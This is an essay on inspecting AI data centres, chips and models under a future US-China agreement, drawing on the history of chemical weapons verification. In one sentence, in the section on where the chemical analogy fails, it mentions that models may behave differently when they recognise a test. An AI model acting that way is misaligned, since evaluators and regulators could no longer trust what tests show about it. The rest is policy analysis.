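# How sovereignty objections shape the inspection of AI data centres, chips and models: lessons from chemical weapons verification

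## What would be inspected, and why states object

AI verification means one party checking what another says about its AI systems. It can use satellite pictures, readings that a machine sends out, or inspections, in which outsiders enter a building or examine the equipment. Several research groups have proposed inspections under a future international agreement on AI, most often one led by the United States and China. No such agreement exists. The states that would be inspected object, and diplomats faced many of the same objections when they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty whose inspectors now enter chemical plants around the world.

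### What an inspector could check

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers process large amounts of text, images or code and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's output. The finished weights fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training and using a model both require compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations they take. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure for the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵. Developers and governments test what a finished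 model can do through model evaluations, which measure, for instance, whether it can write working attack code.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why most proposals start from compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that draw measurable power, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The Board also finds that outsiders cannot reliably verify what is inside a model with present techniques. Inspectors would therefore check facts about machines and procedures, and infer the rest.

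An agreement also has to turn its aims into claims that an inspector can check, such as "No training run in this building has used more than 10²⁶ operations since January" rather than "AI development shall be safe". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published in November, examines this step before turning to methods. The claims below come mostly from Wasil and colleagues, the UN board and the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The last column lists what a host would probably want to withhold.

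| Object | A claim to confirm | What the host may want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The country's total number of chips, or their energy use, matches its declaration | National capacity |
| Chips | They are where the owner says, and nobody has altered them | Supply routes, chip design |
| Data centre | It holds the declared equipment and has no hidden rooms | Layout, customers, military users |
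| Training run | It stayed under an agreed size, or had a licence | Training methods and data |
| Model weights | The model that the testers examined is the one in use | The weights themselves |
| Model evaluation | The developer ran the agreed tests and reported the true results | Test questions, dangerous abilities found |

How many of these rows matter depends on how ambitious the agreement is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. Their proposal would need nearly all of the rows. A promise to run certain safety tests before release would need only the last two.

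Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods. A state can use five of them without the host's consent: satellite and infrared images, informants, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two rely on functions in the chips, one to track location and one to report forbidden uses. Sovereignty objections apply mainly to the inspections and the chip functions, which also give the most direct evidence of what a training run did.

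*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Each concession to a host state therefore reduces assurance, the justified confidence that inspectors would find a violation if there were one.

### The chemical model

The CWC, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and obliges members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the OPCW's staff at roughly a hundred inspectors. In a routine inspection, they visit a facility that the state has declared, such as a plant that makes chemicals with both civilian and military uses. A challenge inspection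 is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, at the request of another member state. In a challenge inspection the host may use managed access, which means it negotiates what the inspectors see and may hide what is unrelated to the treaty. If it hides something, it must try to show its compliance in another way. Negotiators reached this arrangement through bargaining between 1984 and 1992, during which they gave up an earlier idea of unlimited inspection.

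The distinction between declared and undeclared sites applies to AI almost unchanged. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for undeclared clusters of chips as a separate task, and acknowledges that inspections would struggle to find a data centre that is underwater or otherwise kept highly secret.

### Five objections

The word "sovereignty" covers at least five different complaints about inspection, which call for different remedies, though speakers tend to use it for every objection. Some of these complaints are reasons to limit what an inspector sees, while others, if accepted, would justify keeping the inspector out.

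Inspections could expose military secrets, a worry the United States government already acts on at home. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for testing the most advanced models for cyber capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the benchmark is to be classified because published thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. Since April 2024 the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment. A government that keeps a test from the public is unlikely to share it with a foreign inspector. The UN board describes a related "transparency-security tradeoff", which is sharpest where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

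The need for secrecy usually justifies limiting an inspection: the host can close off a room, or allow an instrument that reports only total power. It justifies refusal only where the fact to be checked is itself the secret. If a treaty caps a country's chips and the country classifies its total, screens and covers can't hide that total from inspectors who have to check it. Keeping a site's location secret is a weaker reason to refuse. Large data centres give off heat that is hard to mask, and Wasil and colleagues expect infrared images to reveal even some that are visually concealed. A state that refuses inspectors in order to hide a very large site may therefore be protecting something its rivals already know.

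Companies have the most direct stake in protecting **trade secrets**, but governments have taken up the issue too. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. The fear of theft is better founded for AI than for chemistry, because an inspector who learns a chemical process still needs a plant, feedstock and skilled staff to use it, while a thief who has a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it.

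Even so, people on both sides who have thought about inspection conclude that access needs limits. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for independent checks that expose neither weights nor trade secrets, and argues that modern cryptography can already supply some of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes confining inspections to the largest clusters and designing them to address the same concern about exposure. It also cites, as a warning, the American pharmaceutical industry's lobbying in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which the industry feared would reveal trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. Calls to limit inspections can end in their rejection if nobody produces limits that the industry trusts.

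**Domestic legal rights.** This objection is the least developed of the five in the AI debate. Wasil and colleagues note that on-site inspection raises privacy concerns, and the UN board expects some actors to see verification as overly intrusive governance of their domestic affairs. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects business premises against unreasonable searches. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body with the most expertise in testing models, works with developers through voluntary agreements and has no power over the release of a model. The Asia Society analysis describes industry unease even about this arrangement, and a fear that voluntary review is the start of a licensing regime. Unlike most chemical plants, data centres also hold the data of customers who have nothing to do with the treaty. The CWC requires the host to grant the greatest degree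 of access that its constitutional rules on searches and property allow. Such rights call for a warrant, a notice period or a domestic statute, but seldom justify a permanent refusal.

One objection is that inspection is a pretext for other aims, such as protecting industry or spying. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have come to serve American industrial policy by shielding chosen firms and giving export controls "a respectable name". Before the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Asia Times reported Chinese state media and commentators as saying that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. American suspicions are also about motive, and concern theft and hacking. Managed access does little to reassure either side, because a host that believes inspectors have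 come to spy will take every question as proof. Rules on who may order an inspection, on what grounds, and with whose instruments might help, but any suspicion that remained would support refusing inspection.

One objection is that inspection would burden states unequally. Dong writes that, from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Xi gave the official version in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai. Its title, cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. The other side could also complain of unequal treatment. If inspectors visited a tenth of all large clusters each year, a country with 60 clusters would receive six visits and a rival with 20 would receive two, although both were under the same rule.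 Covering more of the equipment during each visit would not change that ratio. The remedy is quotas, reciprocity and jointly written tests, so the objection is a much stronger argument for redesigning inspections than for limiting or refusing access.

A further objection rejects international oversight from the outset. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios as saying after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. This is an objection to the authority of an international body, and it would stand however discreet the body's inspectors were. Taken literally, though, it applies more to an OPCW for AI than to two governments checking each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear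 Forces Treaty of 1987. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China first held an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration, but talks resumed in 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September and discussed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The summit that followed produced a regular dialogue and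 a channel for incidents, with a further round of talks due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) records both governments' statements. Stan notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action. That week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent.

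None of this gives either side a right to check anything. An incident channel depends on a state reporting on itself, and nobody has announced how an outsider would confirm that a human took part in a military decision. Some preparatory work has begun outside government. Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These correspond loosely to the UN board's list of human-led audits, cryptographic records and hardware that attests to its own use. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Researchers from both countries signed the text, which is some evidence that the topic can be discussed, though it commits neither government. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could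 Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already identified verification research as a suitable area.

Companies' positions on inspection are also mixed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A lack of suitable institutions may matter as much as mistrust. The Asia Society analysis finds that neither the US nor the Chinese government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate models and the authority to act on the result, so even a president willing to accept inspections would have trouble choosing an office to receive the inspectors.

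### Where the chemical analogy fails

Chips have mostly lawful uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a computing cluster that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. This slightly overstates the difference, because the chemical weapons treaty also covers ordinary industrial substances such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. But an OPCW inspector at a declared plant can look for a short list of chemicals that should not be there, while in a data centre the permitted and forbidden activities use the same machines. The hosts' demand for limits is stronger than it was in chemistry because almost everything an inspector would see is someone's legitimate business.

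A dangerous capability is also harder to define than a listed chemical. An instrument can show, within its margin of error, whether a sample contains the chemical. Whether a model's capability for cyber attack counts as dangerous depends on the tests, how much effort the testers put in and where they set the threshold. Dong points out that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The American benchmark adds to the difficulty, because two states cannot jointly apply a threshold that one of them keeps secret. Agreements may have to regulate things inspectors can count, such as chips or training operations, even though these are only rough measures of danger.

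AI also changes faster than chemical weapons. The CWC's 1997 procedures still largely hold because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months. The UN board reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of about 256 in the little over four years that the CWC took to pass from signature to entry into force. A limit set at the size of the largest training run at signature would cover far more developers and buildings by the time the treaty took effect, and hosts who had consented to a few visits would face many. An AI agreement therefore needs a way to revise its thresholds and procedures without a new treaty each time, but this means states must consent in advance to inspections whose reach they cannot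 yet know.

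## How chemical weapons negotiators gave up unlimited inspection

Negotiators took fifteen years to agree on how much access foreign chemical weapons inspectors should have. The Soviet Union at first refused compulsory inspection. The United States then demanded inspection anywhere and at any time, but reversed its position after the Soviet Union accepted that demand. In 1992 the negotiators settled on managed access.

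### From self-policing to "anytime, anywhere"

In July 1977 American and Soviet diplomats met in Geneva to discuss a ban on chemical weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that the American representative, Adrian Fisher, asked for on-site confirmation that states had destroyed their stockpiles, and for investigations of suspected violations. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Likhatchev, preferred "national control", under which each state would police itself. States could also exchange information, consult each other about doubts and take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. He argued that a state's decision to join the treaty was enough of a guarantee that it would comply, and that control should not violate sovereign rights or disclose military or commercial secrets. Fisher replied that international control would be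 a check on national control.

Bernauer's guide to the negotiations, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), traces how Soviet objections to inspection narrowed. In a joint report of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the possibility of inspections on request, though Moscow held that the state receiving a request could refuse. In 1982 Moscow agreed to regular international inspections at the sites where states would destroy their stockpiles, and at the one small plant where each state might still make the most toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In February 1984 it accepted a continuous presence at destruction sites. States would themselves have declared all of these places, so the remaining dispute about sovereignty concerned the civilian chemical industry and undeclared sites, where a cheat would be most likely to hide something. The United Kingdom's *Verification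 and Compliance*, also from February 1984, called challenge inspection essential because regular visits to declared facilities would not necessarily reveal a violation.

Vice-President George Bush brought a complete American draft treaty to Geneva on 18 April 1984. It gave states no right to refuse inspection, and became known by its document number, CD/500, and the slogan "anytime, anywhere". The practical argument for it was that a chemical weapons plant looks much like a peaceful one from a satellite, and only the superpowers had good satellites, so other states could not check compliance for themselves. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* calls the proposal revolutionary and says it shocked other governments. At the time, the two superpowers had not carried out even a routine inspection of each other's weapons sites.

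The terms of CD/500 were narrower than the slogan suggested. The draft required states to admit inspectors to military sites and other government facilities, with 48 hours' notice according to Bernauer. The host could refuse inspections at other sites, because the drafters had in mind the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Only a panel of five governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could order a compulsory inspection.

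The Soviet government objected to the draft's distinction between public and private property. In its reply, *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, it complained that the draft would open all industry in a socialist state to inspection, because the government owned the factories, while exempting most American firms. It also repeated the 1977 complaint about military and commercial secrets and accused Washington of proposing terms that it knew others would reject. The objection about ownership had merit, and in April 1986 the United States extended compulsory inspection to private facilities that supplied its government. Moscow still wanted the rule to cover every private plant, including those of American companies abroad.

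### The Soviet reversal

Britain proposed a compromise in 1986. A state facing a challenge inspection could, in exceptional cases, offer alternatives to full access, such as observation from outside the building or samples from the ground around it. The United States did not support the idea.

The Soviet Union then changed its position in steps. In February 1987, it accepted compulsory challenge inspections at declared facilities and in cases of suspected use. A month later, it acknowledged for the first time that it had chemical weapons. In August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted short-notice inspections without a right of refusal, and the government later endorsed the American version, which gave the host less protection than Britain's. In October, it invited about 130 officials from 51 countries, and 50 journalists, to see chemical munitions at its Shikhany facility. Some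 critics suspected that it had hidden other types.

Bernauer credits the British proposal with preparing the way, but attributes the reversal mainly to internal changes in the socialist countries. The sequence of events supports that view. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the essentials of a plan it had called absurd in 1984, and asked for less protection of secrets than Britain was offering. Better procedures had not resolved its objection. AI negotiators should therefore expect some objections to persist however much inspection design improves, and to disappear later for largely unrelated reasons.

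The prospect of a treaty also brought in the chemical industry, which had taken little interest until then. In October 1987 the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 90% of American chemical manufacturing, endorsed the treaty and urged Washington to press for protection of confidential business information. The association opposed any expansion of the checks planned for civilian plants, and said that a foolproof system of routine checks was not feasible. Industry experts met the negotiators several times in Geneva, and in September 1989, at a conference in Canberra, the world's chemical industry gave the treaty its first joint endorsement. Bernauer expected this contact to remove sources of opposition before national parliaments voted. It left the negotiators less freedom over civilian plants, but the biological weapons talks later showed that an industry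 that had not been persuaded could obstruct a treaty.

### Fears of abuse

Resistance now came mainly from states outside the two blocs. Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China worried that a rival could demand an inspection to embarrass them or to gather intelligence. Kamal (1989), writing in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* as Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, described wider fears among developing countries. They feared that the treaty would treat the existing possessors of chemical weapons as responsible and everyone else as suspect, and that it would deny them ordinary chemical technology. They also feared that developed countries would take more than their share of seats on the Executive Council, the body of member states that would supervise the treaty. A government with these fears would see challenge inspections as another way for stronger states to exert power.

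Delegations put forward several safeguards against abusive requests. Bernauer's account shows why none of them had won general agreement by the end of 1989.

| Safeguard | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A panel of five states orders each inspection (United States, 1984) | Most delegations wanted every state to have the right to start one, and the panel's single non-aligned member would often have the deciding vote |
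| The victim of an abusive request receives compensation (Soviet Union, 1987) | Moscow defined neither abuse nor the form of compensation |
| A state that abuses the procedure loses its treaty rights | Nobody defined abuse or said who would judge it |
| Quotas limit how many inspections each state can request and must accept | Quotas restrict the amount of abuse without preventing it |
| The host offers alternatives to full access (Britain, 1986) | Delegations disagreed about what should happen if the challenger rejected the offer |

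Bernauer calls the disagreement over alternatives the "last word" problem. Most Western and socialist states wanted the inspection to go ahead in full if the two sides could not agree within a set time. China seemed to favour letting the inspectors decide. Pakistan and some other developing states preferred to send the dispute to the Executive Council, which others expected to delay or vote on political grounds. Many observers thought fear of retaliation would restrain abuse better than any formal rule, since a state that made a frivolous request could expect one in return.

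### Britain tests the rule on its own sites

While this argument continued in Geneva, Britain ran six practice challenge inspections at its own government facilities. In July 1990 it gave the other delegations its 25-page analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990) describes what went wrong and how the organisers changed their methods. Cooper was technical adviser to the British delegation and had an interest in presenting the programme as a success, but he is frank about the early exercises.

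The problem was hard because another state could ask to see sites as different as a chemical plant, a nuclear missile factory and a military command centre, and the host could not plausibly deny that the place existed. The requesting state would also have the right to send an observer to watch the inspection without joining the team.

In the early exercises, the hosts conceded as little as possible at each stage, and the inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch". Sometimes they got into a building and found it empty. This made them more suspicious, and they pressed harder for access elsewhere. By resisting, the hosts had protected nothing and used up goodwill they needed for the rooms that did hold secrets.

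The organisers then tried letting the inspectors choose which areas to enter. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the team choose a fifth of the bunkers. The inspectors waited while staff covered the parts of the weapons that the team was not allowed to see, and someone checked that staff carried nothing out. At a site that designed and made components for nuclear weapons, the hosts refused unrestricted entry to one very sensitive building. They divided it into about forty zones and let the inspectors choose up to a fifth of them. Staff covered things there too, but only objects or areas too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty.

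This procedure, random selective access, kept the inspectors from learning how many weapons the station held or what the sensitive building was for. The team included a nuclear scientist, which made this a serious test of secrecy. In return, the inspectors could choose which rooms to enter, and the host could not have predicted their choice. Cooper thought this practically ruled out hidden chemical weapons, but that claim is too strong when four-fifths of the rooms stay closed.

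Staff also took ordinary precautions, locking papers in safes, logging off computers and taking care over what they said. Cooper's main advice was that hosts should decide in advance, for each site, the smallest part of a missile, an aircraft or a room that they must hide. A host can first offer restricted access, which may be enough, and then allow more, up to that limit, if the inspectors are not satisfied. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports the British lessons as John Walker of the Foreign Office later presented them. According to Walker, a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Hosts could also be too helpful, which made inspectors feel they were being led.

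These exercises were only one source of managed access. Bernauer, writing at the end of 1989, attributes the phrase to the United States, which had proposed it instead of Britain's "alternative measures". Britain contributed procedures that officials had tried on real secrets.

Other countries ran trial inspections of varying difficulty. According to the news chronology published with Cooper's article, France began in June 1990 with an army ammunition depot it described as "not particularly sensitive", and concluded that it needed further trials. The CBW Events catalogue *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a February 1991 report on two joint British and German exercises and a June 1991 report on British practice inspections at civilian chemical plants.

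Poland inspected two Soviet military depots on its territory on 17 and 18 April 1991. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and First Plenary Meeting* (1991) contains both governments' accounts. The Soviet hosts admitted the team to the first depot within two hours of its arrival at the point of entry. The inspectors found no chemical weapons, which supported the Soviet Union's declaration that it kept none abroad. The hosts refused no request for access, so the exercise taught the negotiators little about how to protect secrets.

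A multinational trial at a German air base that May went further. Argentina, one of the states that had been wary of challenge inspections, took part, and its ambassador described the trial to the Conference in August. He called the inspection highly intrusive but compatible with the confidentiality that military sites need. He also listed what still needed work, including the role of observers, how to secure the site and the team's communications. One speech is not enough to establish how much the trial changed Argentine policy, but the ambassador did use the trial to argue for a strong inspection system.

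### The American retreat of 1991

Once Moscow had accepted compulsory inspection, the American military had to take seriously the possibility of foreign inspectors at its own bases. In January 1991 the American negotiator Bob Mikulak and his Soviet counterpart, Nikita Smidovich, met privately near Geneva. *Lunch with Bob Mikulak and Nikita Smidovich on 29 January 1991* (1991), a note of their conversation, says the main difficulty in the bilateral talks lay in the United States, where the military objected to the risk of challenge inspections at its installations. Mikulak doubted there would be a treaty within two years. A U.S. Army article on the draft treaty called "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal" an "ominous phrase". The American military was now making an objection that Soviet diplomats had made in 1977, against a rule its own government had proposed.

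In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* of 13 May, President Bush (1991) changed the American position by renouncing any use of chemical weapons, including retaliation, once the treaty was in force, and committing the United States to destroying its whole stockpile within ten years. On suspect sites he promised only "new and effective verification measures", without saying what would happen to the 1984 demand for inspection "anywhere, anytime". The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported that week that Washington had not officially abandoned that demand, though observers of the talks saw it moving towards managed access. The newspaper described this as a British proposal under which sensitive equipment could be covered or inspectors could enter only randomly chosen parts of a building.

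On 15 July the United States proposed a new text on challenge inspections, co-sponsored by Britain, Australia and Japan. Ten days later a British member of parliament asked whether the government still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister, Douglas Hogg, replied that "intrusive challenge inspections" would be an essential element of the treaty, but he did not repeat any of the three conditions in the question (Hansard, 1991).

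In their speeches to the Conference on Disarmament on 8 August, Poland, Argentina and Egypt took it for granted that an inspected state could hide something. They were now discussing how much it could hide, how long it could delay and what it owed in return. Poland called the July text a good basis for further work. Argentina welcomed the text for taking up several points from the German trial, but did not want to lose certain protections: inspectors should reach the site quickly, since delay would turn a challenge into a "phased warning", and the treaty should spell out in detail any substitute for physical access. Egypt's ambassador called advance consent to the inspection of any site "a bold challenge to the concept of sovereignty", but still hoped to see it in the treaty, together with a right to protect national security and industrial secrets and a rule against abusive requests.

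On 11 October, the committee chairman set out the results of further consultations in a four-page text, *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991), as a basis for the final drafting.

### The bargain in Article IX

The negotiators completed the treaty in September 1992. Article IX still allows a state to request an inspection "anywhere", but only to resolve a question about compliance. The host must let the team in and give it access within the site to establish the relevant facts. Managed access lets the host protect unrelated secrets if it makes every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means.

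Much of this was already in the working papers that Bernauer summarised in 1989. Under those papers, the host had the right and the obligation to demonstrate compliance, and inspectors were to use the least intrusive methods that would work. The papers had treated alternatives to access as an exception, but the treaty made the protection of secrets a regular right of the host. The treaty also dealt with the "last word" problem indirectly. Inspectors cannot force their way into a room, but their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so a host's refusal to open a room is recorded.

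The treaty kept the safeguards against abuse but changed them. The American panel would have had to approve an inspection before it began. Under the treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it by a three-quarters vote. The Soviet idea of a financial penalty became a requirement that the Council consider charging the requesting state for an abusive inspection.

American critics saw the outcome as a surrender. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists dropping "any time, anywhere" among the unilateral American concessions that sped up the talks. The foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* argues that inspectors could not catch a violator determined to hide its activities, and points out that many of the chemicals are also used in fertilisers and pesticides. Supporters thought the essential right had survived. Issues in Science and Technology's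 *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* says the treaty obliges the United States to accept challenge inspections at any time and place on its territory, and criticises later American legislation for contradicting that obligation. It adds that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had agreed to the verification terms.

CD/500 never offered the unlimited right that the word "surrender" implies the United States gave up. It let hosts refuse inspection at many private sites and made compulsory inspections depend on a panel's approval. By 1991 the American military was resisting even these limited inspections at its own bases. Bernauer also cites experts who already thought a comprehensive ban unverifiable while "anytime, anywhere" was still American policy. The critics have a stronger case about determined cheats, because every cover and closed room gives a violator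 somewhere to hide things. Tucker thought a challenge inspection was unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, though it might reveal a pattern of anomalies.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, so it remained untested whether the compromise would catch a violator. Based on the negotiating record, "workable compromise" is the fairer description, because nobody had shown that the major powers would accept the stricter rule at their own sites.

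### Lessons for AI negotiators

A government proposing AI inspections should first test its draft on the data centre it would least like a rival to enter. The American proposal of 1984 was not replaced until 1991, and the military's objections were still holding up the talks that year. An early test at an American base would probably have brought out those objections sooner. A test for AI would need to include the intelligence agencies and the companies with the most valuable model weights, because they could block the agreement later.

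The quarrel over state ownership could easily return in negotiations over AI. Private companies carry out most American frontier training, so a rule that covered only government data centres would miss it. Covering only commercial data centres would leave out military computing. It would be better to base the duty to admit inspectors on the chips or training operations at a site than on whether its owner is public or private. The draft agreement should also say what happens when a host and an inspector disagree about access to a closed room, because negotiators who leave this open will have to settle it later, when each side is less willing to compromise.

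Trials are most useful before the wording is fixed, because diplomats can still change a rule that fails. A British exercise that went badly showed that an empty building could make inspectors more suspicious, which few drafters would have predicted. The Polish exercise was too easy to teach as much. An AI trial should therefore use a site with real secrets, such as a data centre where a classified customer shares the building with ordinary ones. The host should try to show, without revealing the classified work, that no training run exceeded the agreed size.

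Some of the trials should also include a planted violation that the inspectors do not know about. Without one, a trial can show whether the host kept its secrets but not whether the inspectors would have caught a cheat. The organisers should publish the failures as well as the successes, at least in outline, so that other governments can judge the method.

Countries can start inspection exercises without a treaty or a rival's cooperation. Britain ran its first six exercises alone, then worked with Germany, and Argentina joined a multinational trial in Germany soon afterwards. An American or Chinese agency could likewise start by sending its own inspectors to one of its own data centres.

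## Who can order an inspection and who can refuse it

The designers of an AI inspection system should first decide who can start an inspection and who can stop it, since the rules on covers, closed rooms and instruments matter only if an inspection goes ahead. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member start a challenge inspection and makes it very hard for the others to stop it. No member appears to have started one in more than 29 years.

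### The vote that stops an inspection

A government that wants a challenge inspection writes to the OPCW's Director-General. It names the country, the airport or border post where the team should arrive, the site, and the treaty articles it believes the other state has broken. It needs nobody's approval, but the Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. The Council may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and only if three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31, vote to stop it.

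As Tucker explains, the threshold is a share of all members, including those absent, so missing the meeting has the same effect as voting for the inspection. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must agree to stop the inspection, and any nine can let it proceed by doing nothing. Twelve hours also gives members very little time to act. In 2002, when Tucker's workshop met, many delegates were based in Brussels and would have had to travel to The Hague and get instructions from their capitals.

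An alternative is to require a majority to approve each inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, takes this approach, requiring 30 of its council's 51 votes. The table compares the two rules, assuming a majority means more than half of all members.

| Situation | Three-quarters must vote to stop | A majority must vote to approve |
|---|---|---|
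| Votes needed in a council of 41 | 31 against the inspection | 21 for the inspection |
| Whom an absent member helps | The state that made the request | The state that faces inspection |
| 16 members for, 13 against, 12 absent | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| A council of two, in which both states vote | The inspection always goes ahead | The inspected state has a veto |

The last row matters most for AI, because an agreement may begin with only the United States and China. Both thresholds would then need both governments' votes, so even a clause requiring "majority approval" would let each government refuse every inspection of its own sites.

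The CWC's rule gives weak protection against requests made in bad faith, because an inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments recognise the request as abusive within half a day. The treaty relies on penalising abuse afterwards. That is reasonable if the worst result is embarrassment or a leaked production process, but no penalty can recover stolen model weights. An AI agreement could still adopt the rule if it separated the decision to send a team from the decision about how close the team gets to the weights.

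A host can also delay an inspection without winning a vote. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists the practical arrangements that members must make for inspectors. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not said where a team should enter the country, 20 had given no usable information about visas, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use. Most of these gaps are probably due to neglect, but a government could use them to gain a few extra days. Smithson notes that any member can also bar individual inspectors without giving a reason. An AI agreement should settle visas, entry points and approved equipment before it enters into force, when no particular site is under suspicion.

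### How American law narrowed the duty

American lawyers raised a constitutional objection to the duty to admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A treaty cannot override the Fourth Amendment, so if the owner of a private site does not consent, the government needs a warrant before it can bring foreign inspectors in. For a challenge inspection, this must be a criminal warrant, which Tucker says must specify where and why the government seeks access. If a site has three owners and all of them refuse, the government needs three warrants. Most other countries' laws implementing the treaty require no warrant from a magistrate.

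A criminal warrant also requires probable cause, meaning evidence that would lead a reasonable person to expect proof of a crime at that place. In a challenge inspection, the evidence belongs to another government, which may have obtained it from a spy or an intercepted call and may not want an American judge to read it. If the judge refuses the warrant, the United States still has to try to show its compliance another way.

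The host also has little time. It must admit the team to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and may need much of that time just to find out who owns the site. Data centres would make this harder, because one company may own the building, another the chips, and dozens of customers the programs and data on them.

The objection is serious, but careful drafting can meet most of it. A government could make advance consent to inspection a condition of the licence to run a large cluster, and could require operators to write matching terms into their customers' contracts. How sites are selected also matters. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a warrant for a routine workplace safety inspection can rest on a neutral plan for choosing sites, without evidence against the particular business. Scheduled or randomly chosen visits would therefore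 face a lower legal barrier in the United States than visits prompted by an accusation.

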